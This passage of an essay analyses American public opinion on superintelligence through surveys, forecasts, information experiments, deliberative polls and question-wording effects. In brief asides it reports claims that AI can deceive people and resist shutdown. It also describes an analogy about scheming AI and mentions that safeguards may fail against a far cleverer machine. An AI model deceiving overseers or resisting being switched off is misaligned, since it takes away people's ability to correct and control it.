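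Eight years later, Pew asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* (Pew Research Center, *What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). The two surveys used different questions, so they don't measure a trend. But the second suggests that a person answering a poll about superintelligence is more likely to be thinking of a chatbot than a killer robot.

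In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, 49% of people who use language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. People who hear superintelligence described as "AI that is smarter than humans" may therefore wrongly conclude that it already exists.

### Forecasts by the public and by experts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public the same questions. Two of the questions used METR's measure of the longest software tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time human experts need to do it. The table gives each group's median forecasts and the share that expected AI to be good for the United States, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI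 Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Positive effect over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

When the survey opened, the longest tasks AI could complete took an hour and a half. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast for the end of the year more than seven months early, and was within half an hour of the other two groups' forecasts. Reaching eight hours would take about 1.4 more doublings. Even at one doubling a year, that would happen around September 2027, earlier than any of the three groups expected.

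All three groups' forecasts look too slow, and the public's two answers are also hard to reconcile. They imply that task length would double in the eight months to December 2026, then take about ten more years to grow less than threefold. Few members of the public had probably heard of METR's measure before, and many probably chose a year that sounded far enough away.

The public has sometimes given shorter timelines for advanced AI than researchers have. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, the median respondent saw a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. AI researchers surveyed two years earlier gave a similar milestone a 50% chance of arriving within about 45 years. But the public's figure may simply mean that respondents didn't know. On average, the same people saw a 49% chance that someone would use weapons of mass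 destruction within ten years, and their answers implied that about eight of 15 global disasters would happen in that time. Zhang and Dafoe suspected that people had stayed close to the middle option, 40–60%, and they may have done the same with machine intelligence.

In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. These answers depend on people's memory of what they had expected, since nobody recorded it beforehand. Some people may also have answered "faster" because they think AI is moving *too* fast. Women were more likely than men to say "faster than expected" (56% against 45%) and, by a similar margin, to say "too quickly" in the Pew survey (68% against 58%).

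The public's forecasts of AI's effect on society barely changed, which is unexpected if half the public really was surprised by AI's progress. In mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and members of the public how large that effect would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8, and it asked the same people again nine months later. The public's average rose by only 0.07 points, from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. People can notice that AI is progressing faster than they expected without changing their view of its long-term effect.

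### In their own words

For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April, then transcribed and sorted them. The firm chose the categories and which quotations to publish, but respondents had to come up with their own reasons.

When asked how they felt about AI in general, 33% of respondents were "concerned but mixed", the largest group. They worried mostly about lack of regulation, jobs, and fakes and misinformation. Extinction was not a common worry, but a few people remarked, unprompted, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. This is close to the central argument against superintelligence, though they didn't use its technical terms.

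Most respondents had little to say about the individual AI companies because they couldn't tell them apart. The exception was Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which people liked or disliked largely because of what they already thought of Musk, much as the voters Converse studied judged policies by the groups they associated with those policies.

The interviewers also read out Musk's claim that AI is a fundamental existential risk and more dangerous than nuclear warheads, and asked whether people trusted him to manage it. Several pointed out the contradiction in warning about AI while building it, and others said his intelligence made him better placed than most. These answers are about Musk because the question was about him, so the survey doesn't show whether people had a view on the risk itself.

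Some answers changed with the amount of detail in the question. People mostly opposed the use of AI in war when asked about it in general. After hearing that the US military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, a plurality supported it. The example may have persuaded them, or they may have been reluctant to criticize an operation that had already taken place. Either way, many do not seem to have had a settled position on military AI.

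For *Where Information Comes From*, CNTI, a research centre for news and technology, interviewed people in the United States and India. They had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and used human words such as "thinking" and "reading". This is weak evidence of ignorance, since AI researchers use the same words in casual conversation, though they can usually explain what they mean if asked.

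### Do people who know more worry more?

The answer depends on which measure of knowledge one uses.

| Measure | Sign of worry | Among those who know most | Among those who know least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having heard of AI (Gottfried and colleagues) | AI will be bad for society | 39% (heard a lot) | 41% (heard a little) |
| Rating one's own knowledge (Quinnipiac University) | Very concerned about AI | 50% (a great deal) | 31% (hardly anything) |
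| Quiz score (Bryson Gillette) | Possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI | 79% (high) | 48% (low) |

People who have heard more about AI are about as likely to expect harm as people who have heard less. The main difference is that fewer of them are unsure, 8% compared with 16%. The table leaves out people who had heard nothing at all because there were only 127 of them. Half of that group were unsure.

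The 19-point gap among people who rate their own knowledge has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is probably real. But people who claim to know a great deal about AI are also more likely to be very excited about it (12% versus 3%). Strong feelings of either kind may lead people to read about AI, or to believe that they understand it.

The quiz produced the largest gap, with high scorers more worried than low scorers and more supportive of regulation. In the same survey, people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, and 46% of them were open to unrestricted development. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report that informed Americans want more regulation, or less, depending on whether it judged how informed people were by their quiz scores or by their own ratings.

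Fear alone could also have raised some people's quiz scores. Respondents who are frightened of AI will tend to say that it can already deceive people and resist being shut down, and the pollsters marked those answers as correct. The pollsters could check for this by rescoring everyone without the alarming items. If the gap remained, it would be much more convincing.

### What people would think if they knew more

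Political scientists have a method for estimating what a public would think if it were better informed and otherwise the same. Larry Bartels used it in 1996 to estimate how American presidential elections would have gone if every voter had been fully informed, and found that incumbents had done about five percentage points better in the actual elections. Scott Althaus then applied it to opinions on policy. The method's estimates are known as enlightened preferences.

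The researcher needs a survey that includes people's opinions, their scores on a quiz and their backgrounds. She fits an equation such as

logit(p) = a + bK + cX + d(K × X)

where p is the chance that a person opposes building superintelligence, K is the quiz score from 0 to 1, and X stands for background, such as education or age. The logit function keeps the predicted chances between 0 and 1. The last term allows knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently. She then sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves their backgrounds alone, and averages the predicted chances.

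Take an invented survey of 1,000 people, 400 of them graduates, with only two possible quiz results.

| Group | Passed the quiz | Of these, opposed | Failed the quiz | Of these, opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 240 | 120 (50%) | 160 | 64 (40%) |
| Non-graduates | 120 | 96 (80%) | 480 | 240 (50%) |

An ordinary poll would report 520 opposed, or 52%. Counting only those who passed gives 216 out of 360, or 60%, but two-thirds of them are graduates, who make up only 40% of the public. The method instead assumes that all 400 graduates would think like the graduates who passed, and all 600 non-graduates like the non-graduates who passed:

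400 × 0.50 + 600 × 0.80 = 680, or 68%.

That assumption is the main weakness. The 120 non-graduates who passed may have learned about AI because it already frightened them. If so, the other 480 could learn the same facts and be no more opposed. If learning changed nobody's mind, the true figure would stay at 52%, but the survey results would look the same whether or not it did. Kahan made the same objection to the idea that people would warm to nanotechnology as they learned about it. Adding more background questions helps only if they capture whatever led some people to learn about AI.

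In a crude version of the calculation using Bryson Gillette's figures, the share who think possible extinction is a good reason not to build superhuman AI would rise from 66% to 79% if everyone answered like the high scorers. This does not adjust for background, although high scorers are older, whiter and more often graduates than the public as a whole, and it has the same problem with the alarming items. The least informed were also the least worried, which suggests that ignorance is not what makes people wary of superintelligence.

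### Which knowledge the question requires

How AI learns may matter more for judging superintelligence than any other fact in these quizzes. Developers train a system on examples and then test it to find out what it does, because nobody wrote its behaviour down. A third of Americans think programmers write the rules a chatbot follows. If that were true, programmers could add a rule requiring it to obey, and they would lose control only through careless programming. A person who doesn't know how AI is trained will find the fear of losing control hard to understand, and may dismiss it for a bad reason.

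Knowing that a chatbot predicts the next word is less useful. Some people conclude from it that such a program could never become superintelligent, while others who know it equally well are terrified. Emily Bender and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both appear in *The AI Doc*, would answer every question on these quizzes correctly, but they disagree about almost all of the implications.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel are unsure about the timing of artificial general intelligence. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. If that happens, this expert sees a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065. Experts also disagree about the consequences. AI systems that could do AI research by themselves might speed up progress enough to transform the economy, but METR (2025) notes that some are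 sceptical of such large effects. Knowing more about current chatbots would not settle that dispute.

A low score on a good quiz is therefore decent evidence that someone lacks a basis for a view on superintelligence. A high score is poor evidence that they have one, because they would also need to know what the experts disagree about, and the quiz questions of 2025 didn't cover that. Bryson Gillette's pollsters told people that superhuman AI was controversial before asking for their opinions. They could have first asked people whether they thought most AI researchers expect it to be safe, most expect it to be dangerous, or researchers disagree with each other.

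## What changes when people are given information

To find out whether learning about AI makes people worry about it, researchers have to give people something to read, watch or discuss and then ask for their opinions, because quiz scores can't show this. Some researchers have shown participants a few headlines, and others have had them spend a weekend with experts.

### One video or article

In 2023, Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people online, in ten groups of 50. Participants answered questions, watched a video or read an article about the danger of AI, and answered the same questions again. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did.

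The videos and articles also had different content, so the format may not explain the difference. A CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking seemed to work especially well, and readers of Georgiadis's summary disagreed about the reason. One credited Hawking's reputation, and another credited how smoothly the writer James Barrat spoke in the same clip. A fair comparison of formats would give some people the video and others its transcript.

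Georgiadis also asked the Observatory's usual open question about possible causes of human extinction. After the video or article, 40% of participants ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time, with results for individual items ranging from 26% to 64%. People who have just watched or read something about AI and extinction are likely to mention AI when asked about extinction, so this mostly shows that they remembered the material. The 40% also leaves out anyone who ranked AI lower. If 15% of people ranked it higher at random and 15% ranked it lower, the material would have had no effect, but this method would show raised awareness in 15%. The average probability is a better measure because it counts decreases as well as increases.

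Every participant saw a warning, so there was no control group to show how answers would have changed without one. Some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found in 2019 that telling participants in online experiments what the researchers expected made little difference to their answers. That is reassuring, but the purpose is much more obvious to someone who answers the same question before and after watching a warning. Georgiadis did not follow up with her participants, so nobody knows how long the increase lasted.

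In a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, participants read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. It was based on an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't tell the honest applicants from the schemers. The analogy gives readers a reason to worry, which a headline about a famous person's fears may not. After reading the explanation, 52% of participants were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were more supportive of federal regulation.

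People can become more worried about extinction without wanting to do much about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the strongest themes for mobilising them and existential risk the weakest. In an Oxford master's project with 1,200 Americans, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, fear and a credible message made people see more risk. But convincing them that regulation would work seemed to matter even more for winning their support for it, perhaps because people who think superintelligence is deadly but can't be stopped have no obvious reason to support a law against it.

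### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction warnings, including Emily Bender, argue that these warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people. Participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second.

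Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the topic would differ between groups but the tone would not. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be.

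The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answers. A dash means that the experiment did not use that measure.

| Opinion | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

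A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step on the five-point scale and nobody else moving. The headlines therefore had a small effect on beliefs about existential harm in both experiments that measured these beliefs this way.

If the critics were right, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is (−0.42), and it narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. These mixed results give the critics little support, though the paper's title states the conclusion a little too confidently.

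People in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

However, people can give every danger on a questionnaire a high rating, while parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing the critics' claim about institutions would require looking at budgets and agendas instead of opinions.

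### Machines that "think"

Framing an issue means emphasizing some aspects of it so that they weigh more in the audience's judgement. In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson and his colleagues showed students one of two television reports about the same Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies.

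Researchers were slow to run experiments of this kind about AI. Only 12.4% of the studies of attitudes to AI that Biały and colleagues reviewed, or about 31, used survey experiments. Many people suspected that describing AI in human terms, such as "thinks" or "decides", misled the public, but few had tested this.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Half of these readers got a version full of human terms. For example, it said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which the researchers called the Doomsday packet. Everyone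 took a reading test on each article, and the analysis included only the 815 people out of 900 who got at least seven of the nine questions right.

The human terms made little or no difference to opinions about who is responsible for harm, whether humans could lose control, whether AI will replace workers, or whether AI is good for society. One or two of the results on teachers were unclear. Hou and colleagues point out that years of reading such language might have an effect that a single session does not.

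The 97 people who read the Doomsday packet came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and became less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for views of AI's effect on society and about 37 times better for confidence in safety testing. Because Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, even a very large one can accompany a small change in opinion.

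The result on loss of control, the topic closest to superintelligence, was inconclusive. Readers rated different statements before and after reading, and if the second set was harder to agree with, it could have hidden an increase in worry. The questions about safety testing also changed, so that result is less certain than the one about society, where the question stayed the same. The other four groups answered the same questions in the same order, so comparing the Doomsday readers with them would largely solve this problem.

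### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

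*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an anonymous survey that audience members took on their phones before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine of them moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

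After the event, people also said how much they had already known about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts moved up. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow the objections, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and might therefore understand human values. That is possible, but only two experts moved at all. Even if experts were as likely to move up as people who knew "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did.

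Another problem is that people rated their prior familiarity after the talk, which could have affected their ratings. Someone who found the talk full of surprises might have decided they had known only a little, while someone who heard nothing that changed their mind might have felt like an expert. Asking before the talk would have avoided this.

Almost everyone at such an event has chosen to be there. The audience's average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question, although that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to a second, and those who were unconvinced may have left sooner. Some people may also have answered out of politeness after an hour with an author who was telling them that everyone might die, although anonymity reduces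 that pressure.

Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator, and the two of them wrote the study. They disclose this and list most of these limitations themselves. Still, a speaker measuring the effect of his own talk has an interest in the result, so it would be better if someone without that interest repeated the study with a control group. The survey is a clear improvement on de Garis's votes because it also asked people beforehand.

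### Persuasion and learning

Suppose two people raise their estimate of the chance of human extinction from 10% to 30% after watching a video. One does so because Stephen Hawking seemed worried and they trust his intelligence. The other has understood that a machine with almost any goal might resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off. Both give the same estimate, but only the second person could explain the argument to a friend or notice a weakness in it.

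Trusting Hawking is not irrational, and most people accept that smoking causes cancer in much the same way, by trusting experts. But this kind of persuasion does not help anyone understand the reasons on both sides, which is the third test of an informed opinion.

The researchers mostly collected numerical answers. Georgiadis collected some written explanations, but her two main measures were how people ranked AI and their estimates of the chance of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs and support for policies. Hou and colleagues tested whether people had understood the articles, but used the scores to exclude careless readers, not to measure what the rest had learned. Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had known before, which is not a test of knowledge.

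The Harvard survey also asked people how confident they were in their estimates. Confidence rose by 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.8 among those who had known a little beforehand. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It may be, but a one-sided sales pitch also makes people more confident, and someone new to a difficult subject might reasonably be less sure after an hour of learning about it.

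A better measure has existed since 2002, when the communication researchers Joseph Cappella, Vincent Price and Lilach Nir proposed asking people to give reasons for their own opinion and then the reasons others might have for the opposite one. Researchers count the relevant reasons on each side. In 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested a harder version, in which people write as though they held the other side's view and try to fool those who really do. Before and after a talk like Soares's, the audience could write a paragraph explaining why some AI researchers think extinction very unlikely. If newcomers did no better the second time, they were probably persuaded without learning much about the dispute.

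Learning can also leave an opinion unchanged. Someone might oppose superintelligence, study the best arguments for it and still oppose it. Their opinion would be better founded, but surveys taken before and after would show no change. This kind of improvement is one of the main arguments for deliberation.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had time to consider it properly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The organisers first poll a random, representative sample. The participants then read a balanced briefing, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Finally, they answer the poll again. A good deliberative poll also has a control group that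 only answers the two polls, to show whether opinion changed for other reasons, such as a news story that week.

In a deliberative poll, researchers teach people about an issue and then ask what they think. The researchers don't have to assume what people would think if they knew more, as they do when they calculate enlightened preferences. But deliberative polls are much more expensive, and their results depend on who agrees to come.

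In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants and a control group of 1,108. The participants spent a weekend on video calls discussing proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them.

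The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries.

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |

The Americans became more favourable towards AI even though the share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in the data they learn from rose by over 11 percentage points. Some of the change in favourability could have come from trying a chatbot rather than from the discussion, because the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5% to 71.3% over the same period.

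Unlike most of the other studies, this one tested knowledge. After a weekend devoted to chatbots, the share of correct answers to one question had risen by 7 to 21 points, depending on the country. The share who knew what kind of data language models learn from rose only from 19.5% to 24.4% in the United States and from 27.7% to 41.3% in Germany. These low scores are discouraging because the argument about losing control depends heavily on how AI learns.

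Chang and colleagues say that the results apply to the general population of each country, but only 9.4% of the people whom the polling company first interviewed took part. Of those invited to the weekend, 39% came and finished, compared with 74% of those assigned to the control group, who only had to fill in another survey. The people who gave up a weekend may have been different to begin with. In Germany, the participants and the control group already differed by a statistically significant amount on 13 of 36 proposals before anyone had deliberated, when chance alone would produce about two. The differences were not large, but they suggest that the two groups were not interchangeable.

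### Does discussion bring people together?

Deliberation sometimes brings people with different values closer together, although Zaller and the researchers who study cultural cognition would expect new information to divide them. Hewitt and colleagues looked at 65 proposals from four Stanford deliberative polls, including the one on chatbots. On average, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

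They then had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six AI chatbots, either about the same proposals or about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The proposals that gained support after these conversations tended to be the ones that had gained support after deliberation, and talking about travel had no such effect. But the gap between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink.

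Perhaps people moderate their views when they hear from fellow citizens who disagree with them, but not when they get similar information from a chatbot. Comparing the chatbot conversations with the deliberative polls can't settle this, because the polls took place between 2019 and 2023 with different people and lasted a weekend rather than ten minutes. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a chatbot could move opinion in the same direction as deliberation by quite different means, so matching results don't show that the chatbot's users learned the same things.

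Deliberation doesn't always narrow differences of opinion between groups. Before the weekend of deliberation in Brazil, men were 7.2 percentage points more likely than women to support making chatbots humanlike. Afterwards, the gap was 13.9 points.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has held further deliberative polls on AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A month later, 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they were wary of using agents for medical or financial tasks, but open to it if, for instance, the agent had to ask for approval before finishing.

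Neither poll was about superintelligence. Participants can suggest a safeguard for a chatbot or an agent and picture how it would work. But experts disagree about whether any safeguard would work on a machine far cleverer than its overseers, and a weekend may be long enough to explain that disagreement but not to resolve it.

### GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. Hundreds of public meetings took place, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. On more than half of the forms, people said that such crops should never be grown in Britain.

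As a measure of public opinion, the forms had the same weakness as the Harvard survey. People who felt strongly about genetic modification were the most likely to spend an evening at a meeting about it. A separate academic survey that summer found that the general public also leaned against the crops, but that many more people were undecided or torn than the forms suggested. A government that held open meetings on superintelligence would probably hear mostly from committed Terrans and Cosmists.

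The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 ordinary people who had not been involved in the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks finding and reading information on their own, and then met again. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks of the crops, although they also saw more merit in some possible benefits, such as new medicines and help for poorer countries. This is evidence against the hope that the public will support a technology once it understands it, but only modest evidence, because even a perfectly random sample of 77 has a margin of error of about 11 points.

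The debate also ended before the results of the government's large field trials came out that October, so people were arguing about the effects on wildlife without the most relevant British evidence. An informed debate about superintelligence would be harder still, because it doesn't exist yet, whereas by 2003 farmers in North America had been growing modified crops for years and anyone could look at what had happened.

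### Who writes the briefing

If information changes opinions, whoever chooses the information can influence the result. A briefing can mention every argument and still favour one side by giving it the best examples or the last word. The choice of experts matters too, since a panel of Soares and an optimistic executive would leave out sceptics like Bender.

Organisers of deliberative polls use several safeguards. In the Meta poll, an advisory committee checked the briefing, which gave arguments for and against each proposal, and the small groups chose which questions to put to the experts. Software ran the discussions and prompted quiet people to speak, so no human moderator could steer the groups. Outside organisations such as the Center for Democracy and Technology checked the materials for the poll on agents. Hewitt and colleagues add that people who disagree about what the public should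 conclude can still agree that the process was fair.

These safeguards do less to prevent bias in the choice of questions than in the answers. Meta, which makes chatbots, helped to run the 2023 poll and chose the four countries. Participants considered how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should stop developing more powerful ones. However balanced the briefing is, a poll can't record support for an option that isn't on the agenda. A deliberative poll on superintelligence would need to include both a ban and building it as fast as possible, or supporters of the missing option would have good reason to reject the result.

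People would also struggle to agree on what counts as balance. If half the briefing is about extinction, readers may conclude that the chance of extinction is about 50%, when the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. But a 5% chance of everyone dying deserves more than 5% of the briefing. Soares and Bender would each object to a briefing that the other thought fair.

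The organisers could instead measure how much the briefing matters by asking opponents of superintelligence to write one version and supporters to write another, letting each side correct the other's factual errors, and giving each version to a random half of the participants. The difference between the two halves' opinions afterwards would show roughly how much the result depended on who wrote the briefing. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take nearly 400 people in each half, about twice as many as took part in the American section of Meta's poll.

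## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Most people who answer a poll about superintelligence see only the question, so they rely on its wording to learn what the issue is and what they can choose from. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that changing a few words can move a result by 15 or 20 percentage points, which is more than most of the shifts in opinion reported in the news.

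### Opinions on a law that never existed

In 1978 George Bishop and his colleagues asked people around Cincinnati whether they agreed with repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had made up. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, about one in ten or fewer gave one. The Washington Post tried the question again in 1995, telling some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Act and others that the Republicans in Congress did. More people then gave an opinion, and many followed their party.

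Such answers are not quite random, because someone who has never heard of the Public Affairs Act can guess from its name that it gives the government more to do and answer according to how she feels about government. People who don't know what superintelligence is could likewise answer from their feelings about the companies building it.

A single word can change people's answers even when they know the subject. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it come to the same thing, but "forbid" sounds harsher. Later experiments by Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz suggested that people without strong feelings tend to say no to both versions. A poll asking whether the government should forbid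 companies to build superintelligence would therefore probably find less opposition to building it than a poll asking whether the government should allow it.

Many people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that 60% of one sample agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In a matching sample, 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. The two statements contradict each other, so the figures should add up to at most 100%, but they add up to 117%.

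*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements about controlling AI. Between 82% and 86% agreed with each, including one that the most powerful systems need a guaranteed off switch. Another eight questions, about federal oversight, used other formats, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Five of these made people choose between two policies. The two sets of questions differ in subject as well as format, so agreement bias may explain only part of the gap. To measure it, the institute would have to ask another group whether they agree that an off switch is unnecessary.

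### Offering "don't know"

Schuman and Presser found that first asking people whether they had an opinion typically raised the share without one by more than 20 points, but often changed the balance between the two sides little among those who still answered. Two polls on the pace of AI fit that pattern. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer and found that 57% thought AI was advancing too fast, 26% at the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 15% weren't sure. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, which almost everyone answered, the figures were 64%, 27% and 8%, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Excluding those who weren't sure raises Blue Rose's 57% to 67%, close to AP-NORC's 64%.

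When a poll leaves out "don't know", more people give answers that don't reflect a real opinion, which researchers call non-attitudes. CBS News (2026) asked in May whether AI companies were trying to replace human workers with AI, and 78% said yes and 22% said no. The results show nobody as undecided, though it is unlikely that every adult has a view on the companies' motives. However, Jon Krosnick and his colleagues argued in 2002 that a "no opinion" option also attracts people who could answer meaningfully but don't want to make the effort, so offering it hides some real opinions.

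### Five polls in the autumn of 2026

Five large American polls asked about the dangers of AI in September and October 2026, soon after Anthropic's researchers and chief executive issued their warnings. The London firm Public First ran one for Politico (reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026), and YouGov ran one for CBS (reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Ipsos ran one for Reuters (reported by The Straits Times) and another for ABC News and the Washington Post (reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Quinnipiac University ran its own. The table gives each question as these sources report it.

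| Poll | Dates and sample | On the danger | On the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults online | Risk that AI destroys humanity: almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% | Pause development 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Most worry that AI models will harm people on their own | Most want to slow down, "very few" want to stop completely |
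| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 adults online | AI companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm: 73% worried | Slowing down would be good 55%, bad 13%; the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; national sample of adults | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival: very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | Four options, including stop until someone can evaluate safety (30%) and slow down (47%) |
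| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI: 33% | Government not doing enough to regulate AI: about two-thirds |

These polls surveyed different people on different days, so part of any difference in their results comes from who answered and what was in the news rather than from the wording. Measuring the effect of wording alone requires randomly assigning different versions of the question to respondents within one poll.

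Even so, some differences are too large for sampling error to explain. Ipsos asked whether AI was good or bad for society in polls for Reuters and ABC, using slightly different words. In the Reuters poll, 39% said AI's impact was negative, 11% said it was positive, and half were unsure or gave no answer. Three weeks later, in the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Among people who took a side, 78% were negative in the Reuters poll and 58% in the ABC poll.

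If opinion did not change in those three weeks, pushing the undecided half to answer added 18 points to "bad" and 31 to "good". People with no firm view would then be less hostile to AI than people who volunteer one, and Schuman and Presser's reassuring pattern would not hold here. A newspaper could cite the same polling company to report either that critics outnumber supporters by more than three to one or that the public is fairly evenly split.

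### Extinction: 17% or 73%

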